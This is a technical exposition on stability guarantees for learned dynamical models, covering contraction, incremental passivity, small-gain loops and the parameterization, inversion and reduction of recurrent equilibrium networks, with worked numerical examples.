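- If the input never exceeds $M$ in magnitude, the state never exceeds $|x_0|+2M$, so bounded inputs give bounded outputs.
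- Writing $\|y\|$ for the square root of the output's energy, the sum of its squares over time, the inequality $\|y\|\le2\|u\|+2|x_0|$ holds. The L2 gain is therefore at most 2.

But under a constant input of 0.8, the model has two stable resting points, 0.8 and 1.6. From $x_0=0$ it goes to 0.8. From $x_0=2$ it passes through 1.8 and 1.7 and approaches 1.6. The two trajectories do not converge, so the model is not contracting. It also has no Lipschitz bound. If the model starts from zero, raising only the first input from 0.8 to 2 permanently moves the output to the other resting point, so an input difference of finite energy causes an output difference of infinite energy.

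A physical example is the frictionless double pendulum. Manchester and colleagues note that its energy keeps its motion bounded, yet large swings are chaotic.

Tran and colleagues also distinguish contraction from convergent dynamics, in which all trajectories approach a single bounded trajectory. The model $x_{t+1}=0.5x_t+t$ is contracting but not convergent, because every trajectory grows without limit. A convergent model can also fail to be contracting if its trajectories approach the common one more slowly than exponentially.

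### Inputs and initial states absent from the data

Suppose a training set contains only sequences that start at zero and have inputs of at most 1. On these data the state of the two-neuron model never exceeds 1, so $g$ is always zero and the model outputs the previous input. Neither the model's fit to these data nor a stability check at the zero equilibrium would reveal the second resting point.

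A trained model has to predict responses to new inputs, usually from an uncertain initial state. Contraction covers both because it holds for every input sequence and every pair of initial states. Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the same argument for learned controllers in *React to Surprises*. These controllers should work over a wide range of operating conditions, including some absent from the training data, so stability around one known equilibrium is not enough.

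Conventional methods have had this problem too. *Incremental Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (Koelewijn and Tóth, 2021) describes tools that treat a nonlinear system as a family of linear ones. Used naively, these tools guarantee stability only at the origin, but a system that tracks a reference or rejects a disturbance operates away from the origin.

### Quadratic constraints on two trajectories

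Contraction doesn't limit how strongly the output reacts to the input. The model $x_{t+1}=0.5x_t+u_t^2$ with output $x_t$ is contracting but has no Lipschitz bound. An incremental integral quadratic constraint (incremental IQC) supplies the missing limit. Following Revay and colleagues, choose matrices $Q\preceq0$, $S$ and $R=R^\top$. The model satisfies the constraint if any two trajectories, with initial states $a$ and $b$, satisfy

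$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Big(\Delta y_t^\top Q\,\Delta y_t+2\,\Delta u_t^\top S\,\Delta y_t+\Delta u_t^\top R\,\Delta u_t\Big)\ \ge\ -d(a,b)\quad\text{for every }T .$$

The function $d\ge0$ allows for different initial states and is zero when they are equal. Writing $\langle\Delta u,\Delta y\rangle$ for the sum of $\Delta u_t^\top\Delta y_t$ over time, the main special cases for equal initial states are:

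| $Q$ | $S$ | $R$ | Constraint | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\tfrac1\gamma I$ | $0$ | $\gamma I$ | $\lVert\Delta y\rVert\le\gamma\lVert\Delta u\rVert$ | Lipschitz bound $\gamma$ |
| $0$ | $I$ | $-2\nu I$ | $\langle\Delta u,\Delta y\rangle\ge\nu\lVert\Delta u\rVert^2$ | incremental input passivity |
| $-2\rho I$ | $I$ | $0$ | $\langle\Delta u,\Delta y\rangle\ge\rho\lVert\Delta y\rVert^2$ | incremental strict output passivity |

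Here $\nu\ge0$ and $\rho>0$. A single inequality can prove both contraction and the IQC. Let $s_t$ be the expression in the large parentheses and suppose that

$$V_{t+1}-\alpha^2V_t\ \le\ s_t .$$

If the two inputs are equal, $s_t$ reduces to $\Delta y_t^\top Q\Delta y_t$, which is never positive, so $V$ shrinks and the model is contracting. If the inputs differ, $V_{t+1}-V_t\le s_t$ still holds because $\alpha<1$. Summing this inequality over time gives the IQC with $d(a,b)=(a-b)^\top P(a-b)$.

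### The physical meaning of passivity

A Lipschitz bound limits how much a system amplifies the energy of a disturbance. Passivity instead limits the energy a system gives to its surroundings, which can never exceed what it initially stored plus what it has received. For example, if $u$ is a force and $y$ is the velocity at the point where it acts, their product is the power exchanged. For a mass on a spring with a damper, *On Energy Conversion in Port-Hamiltonian Systems* (2021) finds that only one quadratic function can account for the stored energy, namely the physical energy of the mass and spring.

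The incremental version applies this accounting to the difference between two motions. For linear systems, incremental passivity is equivalent to ordinary passivity, as *On differentially dissipative dynamical systems* (2013) notes, but nonlinear components can be passive without being incrementally passive. Sepulchre, Chaffey and Forni (2022), in *On the incremental form of dissipativity*, give the example of a nonlinear resistor. It is passive if voltage and current always have the same sign, because it then absorbs power. It is incrementally passive only if the current never falls as the voltage rises. A resistor whose current does fall over some range of voltages has negative resistance there, and engineers combine such devices with a battery to build oscillators, chaotic circuits and memories with two stable states.

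Incremental passivity can be surprisingly strict. Sepulchre and colleagues point out that a capacitor satisfies it only if its voltage is proportional to its charge. If the voltage instead rises more steeply at high charge, slightly separating the charges of two copies of the capacitor takes little energy at low charge. Feeding both copies the same current then moves them to the steep part, where bringing their charges back together returns more energy than the separation took. This cycle can be repeated forever, so no finite $d(a,b)$ bounds the net energy returned.

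In discrete time, the output $y_t$ of a passive model must also depend on the current input $u_t$. If it depended only on earlier inputs, one could choose each $\Delta u_t$ opposite in sign to $\Delta y_t$, which would make the sum negative.

Strict output passivity implies a Lipschitz bound of $1/\rho$, since $\rho\|\Delta y\|^2\le\langle\Delta u,\Delta y\rangle\le\|\Delta u\|\,\|\Delta y\|$. *Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN* combines the input and output versions in the condition

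$$2\langle\Delta u,\Delta y\rangle\ \ge\ \sigma\|\Delta u\|^2+\eta\|\Delta y\|^2 ,$$

where $\sigma$ is a positive number, not the activation. This bounds sensitivity from both sides. For example, $\sigma=\eta=0.8$ guarantees that $\|\Delta y\|$ lies between 0.5 and 2 times $\|\Delta u\|$.

### The incremental small-gain theorem

Connect two systems $H_1$ and $H_2$ in a loop with external input $u$:

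$$e=u-H_2(y),\qquad y=H_1(e).$$

If they have Lipschitz bounds $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ with $\gamma_1\gamma_2<1$, the loop has exactly one solution for every input of finite energy, and the loop itself has a Lipschitz bound. Chaffey, Kharitenko and colleagues (2024), in *A homotopy theorem for incremental stability*, give a short proof. A solution is a signal $e$ that the map $K(e)=u-H_2(H_1(e))$ leaves unchanged. Since

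$$\|K(e)-K(e')\|\ \le\ \gamma_1\gamma_2\,\|e-e'\| ,$$

$K$ shrinks all distances by a fixed factor, so by Banach's theorem it has exactly one fixed point. For two external inputs, the first equation of the loop gives $\|\Delta e\|\le\|\Delta u\|+\gamma_1\gamma_2\|\Delta e\|$, and therefore

$$\|\Delta y\|\ \le\ \frac{\gamma_1}{1-\gamma_1\gamma_2}\,\|\Delta u\| .$$

A machine with bound 4 and a controller with bound 0.2 give a product of 0.8 and a loop bound of 20. Lowering the controller's bound to 0.1 reduces the loop bound to 6.7. If both systems are also contracting, the loop is too. Barbara and colleagues state a more general form of this result for incremental IQCs.

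Ordinary gains don't suffice for this argument. The function $g$ from the two-neuron model has gain $\tfrac12$, but the loop $e=0.8+g(e)$ has three solutions, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6.

The product of the two Lipschitz bounds must also be strictly below 1. Chaffey and colleagues connect $y=-\arctan(e)$ in a loop with $H_2(y)=y$, which gives $e-\arctan(e)=u$. The slope of arctan between any two different points is below 1, but its smallest Lipschitz bound is exactly 1. Near zero, $e-\arctan(e)$ is about $e^3/3$, so an input of 0.000009 produces $e\approx0.03$, which is more than 3,000 times as large. Smaller inputs give even larger ratios, so the loop has no Lipschitz bound.

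### Passivity in a loop

The small-gain theorem uses only the size of the signals, so it cannot certify loops in which strong feedback is harmless. With $H_1(e)=e$ and $H_2(y)=ky$, the loop gives $y=u/(1+k)$, which is stable for every $k\ge0$, but the theorem covers only $k<1$.

Passivity covers the rest. Let $H_1$ be strictly output passive and $H_2$ input passive with $\nu=0$, both in the incremental sense. Then

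$$\langle\Delta u,\Delta y\rangle=\langle\Delta e,\Delta y\rangle+\langle\Delta H_2(y),\Delta y\rangle\ \ge\ \rho\|\Delta y\|^2 ,$$

so the loop has the Lipschitz bound $1/\rho$, however large the gain of $H_2$ is.

This calculation assumes that the loop has a solution, but a theorem of Chaffey and colleagues removes that assumption if both systems have finite Lipschitz bounds. The proof replaces $H_2$ by $\tau H_2$ and raises $\tau$ from 0 to 1 in small steps. The loop keeps the bound $1/\rho$ throughout, so by the small-gain theorem it still has a unique solution after each step smaller than $\rho/\gamma_2$, and finitely many such steps reach $\tau=1$.

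Passivity is useful in robotics because a robot touches objects whose properties its designer doesn't know. *Converse passivity theorems* (2017) shows that, under mild assumptions, a system has a finite L2 gain in a loop with every passive system if and only if it is strictly output passive. This result concerns ordinary rather than incremental passivity.

Delays and saturation often destroy passivity at high frequencies. *A rolled-off passivity theorem* (2021) addresses this case by guaranteeing a Lipschitz bound for the loop if the systems satisfy an incremental small-gain or passivity condition for every pair of trajectories.

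### Constant and state-dependent metrics

The matrix $P$ defines a metric, a rule for measuring the distance between two states. A constant $P$ measures a difference in the same way everywhere, so it can fail to show that a system is contracting. For example, the two-neuron model without input moves the states 1 and $\tfrac43$ to 0 and $\tfrac23$, which doubles their distance. The model has a single state variable, so a constant $P$ only changes the units, and the distance still doubles. If each unit of length above 1 counts as four, however, the distance between 1 and $\tfrac43$ is $\tfrac43$ and falls to $\tfrac23$. Every other distance also falls by at least half at each step, so the model without input is contracting.

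In general, a state-dependent metric replaces $P$ with a matrix $M(x)$ that has fixed positive lower and upper bounds. With $J$ for the derivative of $f$ with respect to the state, the condition is

$$J(x,u)^\top M\big(f(x,u)\big)\,J(x,u)\ \preceq\ \alpha^2M(x)\quad\text{for all }x\text{ and }u .$$

The distance between two states is the length of the shortest path between them, measured with $M$. The fourfold weighting fails this condition once inputs are allowed, because an input can push the state back above 1 after each step. No other metric satisfies it either, because the model has two resting points under the input 0.8.

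State-dependent metrics are harder to find because $M$ is an unknown function that appears at both the current and the next state. Sepulchre and colleagues note that most applications therefore use a constant quadratic function, although this is restrictive. Koelewijn and Tóth also use one. The resulting inequality is linear in $P$ but must hold for every state and input. They reduce it to a tractable set of convex conditions by embedding the model in a family of linear models, which makes the test more conservative.

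For networks with slope-restricted activations, the multiplier $\Lambda$ covers all the activation slopes at once, so a constant metric $P$ gives a single LMI. Manchester and colleagues used state-dependent metrics in earlier work, but Revay and colleagues use a constant $P$ for their recurrent equilibrium networks.

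## Recurrent equilibrium networks

The recurrent equilibrium network (REN) of Revay and colleagues is a linear dynamical system in feedback with an equilibrium layer.

### Structure

With $n$ states and $q$ neurons, the model is

$$\begin{aligned}
x_{t+1}&=Ax_t+B_1w_t+B_2u_t+b_x,\\
v_t&=C_1x_t+D_{11}w_t+D_{12}u_t+b_v,\\
y_t&=C_2x_t+D_{21}w_t+D_{22}u_t+b_y,\\
w_t&=\sigma(v_t).
\end{aligned}$$

The vector $v_t$ holds the inputs of the neurons and $w_t$ their outputs. Each matrix carries one kind of signal to one destination:

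| Destination | From the state | From the neurons | From the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next state | $A$ | $B_1$ | $B_2$ |
| Neurons | $C_1$ | $D_{11}$ | $D_{12}$ |
| Output | $C_2$ | $D_{21}$ | $D_{22}$ |

If $D_{11}=0$, the neurons form one ordinary hidden layer. Otherwise they also take one another's outputs as inputs, and $w_t$ solves an equilibrium equation at every time step. Revay and colleagues suggest thinking of the neurons as a fast process that reaches equilibrium before the slow state $x_t$ updates.

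### The contraction inequality

Take two trajectories with the same input. The biases and the input cancel in their difference, which leaves

$$\Delta x_{t+1}=A\Delta x_t+B_1\Delta w_t,\qquad \Delta v_t=C_1\Delta x_t+D_{11}\Delta w_t .$$

The slope constraints, weighted by $\Lambda$, give

$$\Gamma_t=2\,\Delta w_t^\top\Lambda(\Delta v_t-\Delta w_t)\ \ge\ 0 .$$

The model is contracting if $V_t=\Delta x_t^\top P\Delta x_t$ shrinks by a fixed factor at every step. For this it is enough that

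$$V_{t+1}-V_t\ <\ -\Gamma_t\quad\text{for all }(\Delta x_t,\Delta w_t)\neq0 ,$$

because the right-hand side is never positive. (The published proof has the sign of $\Gamma_t$ reversed.) Substituting for $\Delta x_{t+1}$ and $\Delta v_t$ turns the condition into

$$\begin{bmatrix}P&-C_1^\top\Lambda\\-\Lambda C_1&2\Lambda-\Lambda D_{11}-D_{11}^\top\Lambda\end{bmatrix}-\begin{bmatrix}A^\top\\B_1^\top\end{bmatrix}P\begin{bmatrix}A&B_1\end{bmatrix}\ \succ\ 0 .$$

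The lower-right block must then be positive definite too, so the equilibrium layer is well-posed.

The inequality takes the sign of each neuron's contribution into account. Consider $x_{t+1}=0.9x_t-1.8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_t)$, which is the same as $-0.9|x_t|$. Adding the magnitudes of the two coefficients gives 2.7 and suggests instability, but $P=1$ and $\Lambda=1.8$ satisfy the inequality. The left-hand side is

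$$\begin{bmatrix}0.19&-0.18\\-0.18&0.36\end{bmatrix},$$

which has determinant 0.036.

For training, the inequality still contains products of unknowns. As with linear models, a redundant form absorbs them:

$$Ex_{t+1}=Fx_t+\tilde B_1w_t+\tilde B_2u_t+\dots,\qquad \Lambda v_t=\tilde C_1x_t+\tilde D_{11}w_t+\tilde D_{12}u_t+\dots,$$

where the dots stand for biases. The condition in these variables is the LMI

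$$\begin{bmatrix}E+E^\top-\tilde P&-\tilde C_1^\top&F^\top\\-\tilde C_1&2\Lambda-\tilde D_{11}-\tilde D_{11}^\top&\tilde B_1^\top\\F&\tilde B_1&\tilde P\end{bmatrix}\succ0 .$$

To see that it implies contraction, take the Schur complement with respect to $\tilde P$ and use

$$E^\top\tilde P^{-1}E-(E+E^\top-\tilde P)=(E-\tilde P)^\top\tilde P^{-1}(E-\tilde P)\succeq0 .$$

The result is the contraction inequality with $P=E^\top\tilde P^{-1}E$. Conversely, any model that satisfies the contraction inequality satisfies the LMI with $E=\tilde P=P$.

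### From free parameters to weights

The LMI puts no zeros or fixed entries into its matrix, so any positive definite matrix will do. The free parameters are a square matrix $X$ with $2n+q$ rows, an $n\times n$ matrix $Y$, and the quantities that don't affect contraction: $\tilde B_2$, $\tilde D_{12}$, $C_2$, $D_{21}$, $D_{22}$ and the biases. The map has five steps:

1. Form $H=X^\top X+\varepsilon I$ and cut it into blocks $H_{ij}$ of sizes $n$, $q$ and $n$.
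2. Read off $F=H_{31}$, $\tilde B_1=H_{32}$, $\tilde P=H_{33}$ and $\tilde C_1=-H_{21}$.
3. Set $E=\tfrac12(H_{11}+\tilde P+Y-Y^\top)$.
4. Choose $\Lambda$ and $\tilde D_{11}$ so that $2\Lambda-\tilde D_{11}-\tilde D_{11}^\top=H_{22}$.
5. Recover $A=E^{-1}F$, $B_1=E^{-1}\tilde B_1$, $B_2=E^{-1}\tilde B_2$, $C_1=\Lambda^{-1}\tilde C_1$, $D_{11}=\Lambda^{-1}\tilde D_{11}$ and $D_{12}=\Lambda^{-1}\tilde D_{12}$.

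Step 4 has many solutions. For a full $D_{11}$, Revay and colleagues add a free vector $g$ and a free matrix $Y_2$ and set

$$\Lambda=\mathrm{diag}(e^{g_1},\dots,e^{g_q}),\qquad \tilde D_{11}=\Lambda-\tfrac12(H_{22}+Y_2-Y_2^\top).$$

This map can produce every model that satisfies the contraction inequality. Multiplying $E$, $F$, $\tilde P$, $\Lambda$ and the other tilde matrices by the same positive number leaves the model unchanged, so one can always scale $H$ up until $H-\varepsilon I$ is positive semidefinite and has a factor $X$.

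For one state and one neuron, take $Y=0$ and

$$H=\begin{bmatrix}2&-0.6&0.5\\-0.6&2&0.8\\0.5&0.8&2\end{bmatrix}.$$

Step 2 gives $F=0.5$, $\tilde B_1=0.8$, $\tilde P=2$ and $\tilde C_1=0.6$, and step 3 gives $E=2$. In step 4, $\Lambda=1$ and $\tilde D_{11}=0$ reproduce $H_{22}=2$. Without input and biases, the model is

$$x_{t+1}=0.25\,x_t+0.4\,\sigma(0.6\,x_t).$$

The slope of $\sigma$ lies between 0 and 1, so the slope of the whole right-hand side lies between 0.25 and $0.25+0.24=0.49$. The distance between two trajectories with the same input therefore at least halves at every step.

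The same $H$ also gives a network with a loop. With $\Lambda=2$, step 4 gives $\tilde D_{11}=1$, so the neuron's output $w$ satisfies $w=\sigma(0.5w+0.3x)$. For ReLU, the solution is again $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.6x)$. For tanh, the solution differs from $\tanh(0.6x)$ but has the same slope at zero.

A user can also prescribe the contraction rate $\alpha$ by replacing $\tilde P$ with $\tilde P/\alpha^2$ in step 3. (Revay and colleagues divide by $\alpha$ because their $\alpha$ bounds the squared distance.) For $\alpha=0.5$, the example has $E=5$ and a slope between 0.1 and 0.196. An $\alpha$ above 1 permits models that expand slowly.

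### Acyclic networks

If $D_{11}$ is strictly lower triangular, each neuron receives signals only from neurons earlier in the list. The software can then compute the neurons one after another and needs no fixed-point solver. Step 4 becomes simple. Write $H_{22}=D-L-L^\top$ with $D$ diagonal and $L$ strictly lower triangular, and set $\Lambda=\tfrac12D$ and $\tilde D_{11}=L$. For example,

$$H_{22}=\begin{bmatrix}2&-0.5\\-0.5&1\end{bmatrix}\quad\text{gives}\quad\Lambda=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&0.5\end{bmatrix},\quad D_{11}=\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{bmatrix},$$

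so the second neuron receives the first neuron's output with weight 1.

Revay and colleagues say that, in their experience, the acyclic version often fits about as well as the full one. *BoBDeLaN* (2026), a robot control method, uses an acyclic REN to infer the robot's current operating context from past measurements.

The factorization is still redundant. With 75 states and 150 neurons, $X$ has 90,000 entries, while $A$, $B_1$, $C_1$ and an acyclic $D_{11}$ together have 39,300.

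### Prescribing a Lipschitz bound or passivity

Now let the inputs differ as well. For an incremental IQC with matrices $Q\preceq0$, $S$ and $R$, let $s_t$ be the quadratic expression in $\Delta y_t$ and $\Delta u_t$ that the constraint sums over time. The condition becomes

$$V_{t+1}-V_t\ <\ s_t-\Gamma_t ,$$

and it again reduces to a matrix inequality. Revay and colleagues split this inequality into a condition on the feedthrough $D_{22}$ alone,

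$$\mathcal R=R+SD_{22}+D_{22}^\top S^\top+D_{22}^\top QD_{22}\succ0 ,$$

and a lower bound on the matrix of the contraction LMI. The direct parameterization changes only in step 1, which becomes

$$H=X^\top X+\varepsilon I+G_1^\top\mathcal R^{-1}G_1-G_2^\top QG_2 ,$$

$$G_1=\big[(D_{22}^\top Q+S)C_2\quad (D_{22}^\top Q+S)D_{21}-\tilde D_{12}^\top\quad \tilde B_2^\top\big],\qquad G_2=\big[C_2\quad D_{21}\quad 0\big].$$

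Both added terms are positive semidefinite.

For a Lipschitz bound $\gamma$ with $D_{22}=0$, they reduce to $\tfrac1\gamma(G_1^\top G_1+G_2^\top G_2)$. In the scalar example, add an input and an output with $\tilde B_2=C_2=1$ and $\tilde D_{12}=D_{21}=0$. The merely contracting model is

$$x_{t+1}=0.25x_t+0.4\sigma(0.6x_t)+0.5u_t,\qquad y_t=x_t ,$$

and its Lipschitz constant with ReLU is $0.5/(1-0.49)\approx0.98$. Prescribing $\gamma=0.1$ adds 10 to $H_{11}$ and to $H_{33}$, so $E$ grows from 2 to 12. All coefficients that lead into the state shrink sixfold, and the Lipschitz constant drops to 0.091.

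The added terms are proportional to $1/\gamma$ when $\gamma$ is large. Any REN that satisfies the contraction LMI does so with some margin, so it also satisfies the Lipschitz version for a large enough $\gamma$. Every contracting REN of this class therefore has a finite Lipschitz bound, although contraction alone doesn't imply one for nonlinear models in general.

If the output should react to the input immediately, $D_{22}$ needs its own parameterization. Take free square matrices $X_3$ and $Y_3$, as large as the larger of the input and output dimensions, and form

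$$M=X_3^\top X_3+Y_3-Y_3^\top+\varepsilon I,\qquad Z=(I-M)(I+M)^{-1}.$$

This is a Cayley transform whose result has norm below 1 because $M+M^\top$ is positive definite. If the input and output dimensions differ, one keeps only the upper-left part of $Z$ that has the right size. For a Lipschitz bound or strict output passivity, scaling and shifting $Z$ gives $D_{22}$. For input passivity, the condition reduces to $D_{22}+D_{22}^\top\succ2\nu I$, and one can use $M$ directly:

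| Property | Feedthrough |
|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound $\gamma$ | $D_{22}=\gamma Z$ |
| Incremental input passivity with $\nu$ | $D_{22}=\nu I+M$ |
| Incremental strict output passivity with $\rho$ | $D_{22}=\tfrac1\rho(I+M)^{-1}$ |

For the two passivity properties, setting $D_{22}=0$ would violate $\mathcal R\succ0$. This matches the earlier observation that a passive discrete-time model must respond to its current input.

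Linear filters can make the guarantee depend on frequency. Suppose a REN with Lipschitz bound $\gamma$ has its input filtered by a stable $W_2$ and its output filtered by $W_1^{-1}$, where $W_1$ and $W_1^{-1}$ are both stable. The combined model then satisfies $\|W_1\Delta y\|\le\gamma\|W_2\Delta u\|$, so it can be sensitive in one frequency range and insensitive elsewhere.

### What the class contains

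According to the survey *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025), the REN was introduced to include many established models as special cases. Setting some of the REN's matrices to zero gives several of these models.

With no neurons, the contraction inequality is $P-A^\top PA\succ0$, so the class contains every stable linear system. If RENs are required to satisfy a given incremental IQC, the class still contains every stable linear system that satisfies it. Manchester and colleagues call this a natural requirement and note that earlier sets of contracting recurrent networks did not meet it. Those earlier sets are special cases of RENs with $D_{11}=0$.

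A REN without a state is the equilibrium network described earlier. This model class includes every deep feedforward network because, for any strictly lower triangular $D_{11}$, multipliers that decrease fast enough from one layer to the next satisfy the well-posedness condition. When $\gamma$ is prescribed, the only feedforward networks in the class are those that satisfy the LipSDP inequality.

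Engineers also build models by chaining a linear system and a static nonlinearity. In a Wiener model the linear system comes first, as when a saturating sensor measures a linear process. A REN has this form when $B_1=0$ and $C_2=0$. In a Hammerstein model the nonlinearity comes first, as when a valve feeds a linear process. A REN has this form when $B_2=0$ and $C_1=0$. In both forms, the weights only need to make $A$ stable and the network well-posed, because a large enough $P$ then satisfies the contraction inequality for the Wiener form, and a large enough $\Lambda$ does so for the Hammerstein form.

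Wang, Barbara and colleagues (2021) give a broader result in *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System*. RENs can approximate any contracting system with a finite Lipschitz bound, provided the activation is slope-restricted and not a polynomial. For every input limit $M$ and tolerance $\epsilon$, there is a REN whose output stays within $\epsilon$ of the system's at all times, for all inputs that never exceed $M$.

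The proof first shows that such a target has fading memory, meaning that an input's influence on the current output decays exponentially with the input's age. Ignoring all but the last $N$ inputs therefore causes only a small error. A REN can store those inputs in a shift register and pass them to a feedforward network, which can approximate any continuous function of them on a bounded set.

The theorem requires "sufficiently large" numbers of states and neurons but gives no estimate of them. The shift register can be much larger than necessary. If an input's influence decays by 1% per step, it takes 459 steps to fall below 1% of its original value, so the register must hold hundreds of inputs, although a linear model may need only one state. Wang and colleagues also don't show that the approximating REN can have the same Lipschitz bound as the target, so a user who prescribes the target's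 exact $\gamma$ has no guarantee of a close fit.

### Random RENs as echo state networks

To build an echo state network from a REN, one draws $X$, $Y$, $\tilde B_2$ and $\tilde D_{12}$ at random, and also $g$ and $Y_2$ if $D_{11}$ is full. One then runs the model on the training inputs, records $x_t$ and $w_t$, and fits $C_2$, $D_{21}$, $D_{22}$ and $b_y$ by least squares. The usual stability test for echo state networks requires contraction in a metric with a diagonal $P$. The REN map also produces models that are contracting only in a metric with a full $P$, so it samples from a strictly larger set.

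Drawing parameters at random doesn't sample that set evenly. In one example, Revay and colleagues use 50 states and 500 neurons and draw the entries of the 600×600 matrix $X$ independently. The diagonal of $X^\top X$ is then much larger than the other entries. By a rough estimate from random matrix theory, the largest eigenvalue of $A$ has magnitude about 0.3, so a disturbance dies out of the linear part within a few steps. Changing the variance of the entries hardly changes this, because it scales $E$ and $F$ alike. A network with longer memory needs correlated columns in $X$.

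### Models with a stable inverse

Some tasks require finding the input that produced a given output, such as the force behind a measured motion. A stable model may have an unstable inverse. The model $x_{t+1}=0.5x_t+u_t$ with output $y_t=2x_t+u_t$ is stable. Solving the output equation for $u_t$ and substituting gives the inverse

$$x_{t+1}=-1.5x_t+y_t,\qquad u_t=y_t-2x_t ,$$

in which a small error in the initial state grows by half at every step.

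*Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN* avoids this with the condition that bounds sensitivity from both sides. In terms of the general constraint it uses $Q=-\eta I$, $S=I$ and $R=-\sigma I$, so that

$$V_{t+1}-\alpha^2V_t\ \le\ 2\Delta u_t^\top\Delta y_t-\sigma\|\Delta u_t\|^2-\eta\|\Delta y_t\|^2 .$$

The paper's matrix inequality has $\sigma$ and $\eta$ swapped. If two trajectories have the same input, the right-hand side is $-\eta\|\Delta y_t\|^2$, so the model is contracting. If they have the same output, the right-hand side is $-\sigma\|\Delta u_t\|^2$, so the same inequality shows that the inverse is also contracting.

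The inverse is again a REN, with weights in closed form. For example, its neuron matrix is

$$\hat D_{11}=D_{11}-D_{12}D_{22}^{-1}D_{21} .$$

This matrix is generally full even when $D_{11}$ is triangular, so the inverse of an acyclic model needs a fixed-point solver. A designer can make either direction acyclic. One generative model, which turns random noise into trajectories, has an acyclic inverse because training evaluates the inverse.

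The experiment compared a four-layer BiLipREN with an ordinary contracting REN of similar size on a simulated chain of four carts joined by nonlinear springs. The input was a force on the first cart, and the output was a noisy measurement of the last cart's position. The table gives the size of the error relative to the true signal. The attacks changed the model's input by up to 0.05 at each step. $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the certified lower and upper bounds on how much the BiLipREN stretches differences between inputs.

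| Model | Forward | Forward, attack | Inverse | Inverse, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracting REN | 0.152 | 0.373 | none | none |
| BiLipREN, μ = 0.01, ν = 8 | 0.179 | 0.287 | 0.381 | 0.610 |
| BiLipREN, μ = 0.1, ν = 8 | 0.216 | 0.321 | 0.415 | 0.452 |
| BiLipREN, μ = 0.1, ν = 32 | 0.181 | 0.298 | 0.422 | 0.466 |
| BiLipREN, μ = 0.5, ν = 8 | 0.298 | 0.390 | 0.399 | 0.411 |

Without attacks, even the best BiLipREN had an 18% larger forward error than the contracting REN, so the paper overstates its accuracy in calling it comparable. Under attack, that BiLipREN usually did better than the contracting REN. The inverse recovered the force with errors of about 40%, but with a larger $\mu$, attacks increased these errors only slightly.

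The condition requires $D_{22}$ to be invertible, so the output must respond immediately to the input, which rules out models with a delay. For systems with delays, one can add a linear layer that preserves the total energy of signals. On a test system with a three-step delay, this layer learned a close approximation of the delay. Its inverse runs backwards in time and therefore only works on recorded data.

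The exact inverse also makes some optimization problems easy. The PLNet idea extends from vectors to trajectories with the cost function $\tfrac12\|\mathcal G(u)\|^2+c$, where $\mathcal G$ is a BiLipREN. Its only minimizer is the input for which $\mathcal G$ outputs zero. In one test, this function was fitted to the costs of 25,000 paths around obstacles, the best of which had a cost of 1,863. The BiLipREN's minimizer had a cost of 1,672 under the true cost function. An LSTM, a standard recurrent network, fitted the costs far more accurately, but the best of 60 gradient searches on it reached only 1,868. A conventional optimizer using the true model reached 1,618 in its best run. This was a single planning problem, so it only suggests that a cost function with one minimum can be more useful than an accurate one.

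### Removing states after training

A large REN may be too slow for a small onboard computer. Shakib (2025), in *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation*, showed how to remove states without losing the guarantee. Choose any $n\times\hat n$ matrix $V$ of full column rank, whose columns span the directions to keep, and set

$$W^\top=(V^\top PV)^{-1}V^\top P ,$$

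where $P$ is the certificate that training has already produced. The reduced model replaces $A$ by $W^\top AV$, $B_1$ and $B_2$ by $W^\top B_1$ and $W^\top B_2$, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ by $C_1V$ and $C_2V$.

One step of the reduced model is one step of the full model from the state $V\hat x$, followed by a projection back onto the chosen directions. The projection is orthogonal in the inner product defined by $P$, so it cannot increase the distance between two states in the corresponding norm. The reduced model therefore satisfies the full model's energy inequality with the same rate, $Q$, $S$ and $R$, and with the certificate $V^\top PV$, even when $\hat n=1$.

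The guarantee does not cover accuracy, which depends on $V$. Shakib chooses $V$ iteratively so that the linear part of the reduced model responds like the original at selected frequencies. The iteration is not guaranteed to converge, but the reduced model keeps its certificate at every step. In a test on a REN with 100 states, 100 neurons and $\gamma=2$, a reduced model with ten states reproduced the response with errors less than a tenth the size of the response. The test REN was randomly generated, though, and a trained model with slow dynamics may be harder to reduce.

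The method also leaves the number of neurons unchanged. In that test, the nine weight matrices shrink from 40,401 entries to 12,321, and 10,000 of the remaining entries belong to $D_{11}$. Further reductions require a nonlinear part that takes less computation. R2DN, a later model without the equilibrium layer, was designed to provide one, and the same projection applies to it.

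## Identifying systems and estimating states with stable models

System identification means building a model of a dynamical system from recordings of its inputs and outputs. For example, engineers might shake an aircraft's wing and use the measured vibrations to build a model that predicts its response to other shaking patterns. State estimation is the related task of inferring a running system's internal state from its sensor measurements. Revay and colleagues tested RENs on both tasks.

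### Simulation error

The simplest way to fit a model is to feed it the measured past at every step and penalize the error of its next prediction. But a model that predicts one step well can still drift away when it runs on its own predictions. Revay and colleagues therefore minimize the simulation error

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\|y_t-\tilde y_t\|^2 ,$$

where $\tilde y_t$ is the measured output and $y_t$ is the output of a model that receives only an initial state and the recorded inputs.

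This loss is harder to minimize. Ribeiro, Tiels and colleagues showed in *On the smoothness of nonlinear system identification* (2019) that the loss gradient can grow exponentially with the length of the simulation if the model is not contracting. For example, if $x_{t+1}=ax_t$ and $x_0=1$, the derivative of $x_t$ with respect to $a$ is $ta^{t-1}$. This stays below 3.9 for every $t$ when $a=0.9$, but reaches 1.25 million after 100 steps when $a=1.1$.

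Training can therefore produce an unstable model of a stable system in two ways. First, a single large step can move the parameters into the unstable region, where the loss may be so steep and jagged that the optimizer cannot return to the stable region. Second, the instability can be too weak to notice over the length of the training data. If a model's state grows by 0.1% per step, a small error grows by a factor of only 2.7 over 1,000 training steps, which noise can hide. Over 10,000 steps the factor is about 22,000. A longer training simulation would reveal this growth, but it would also make the loss steeper.

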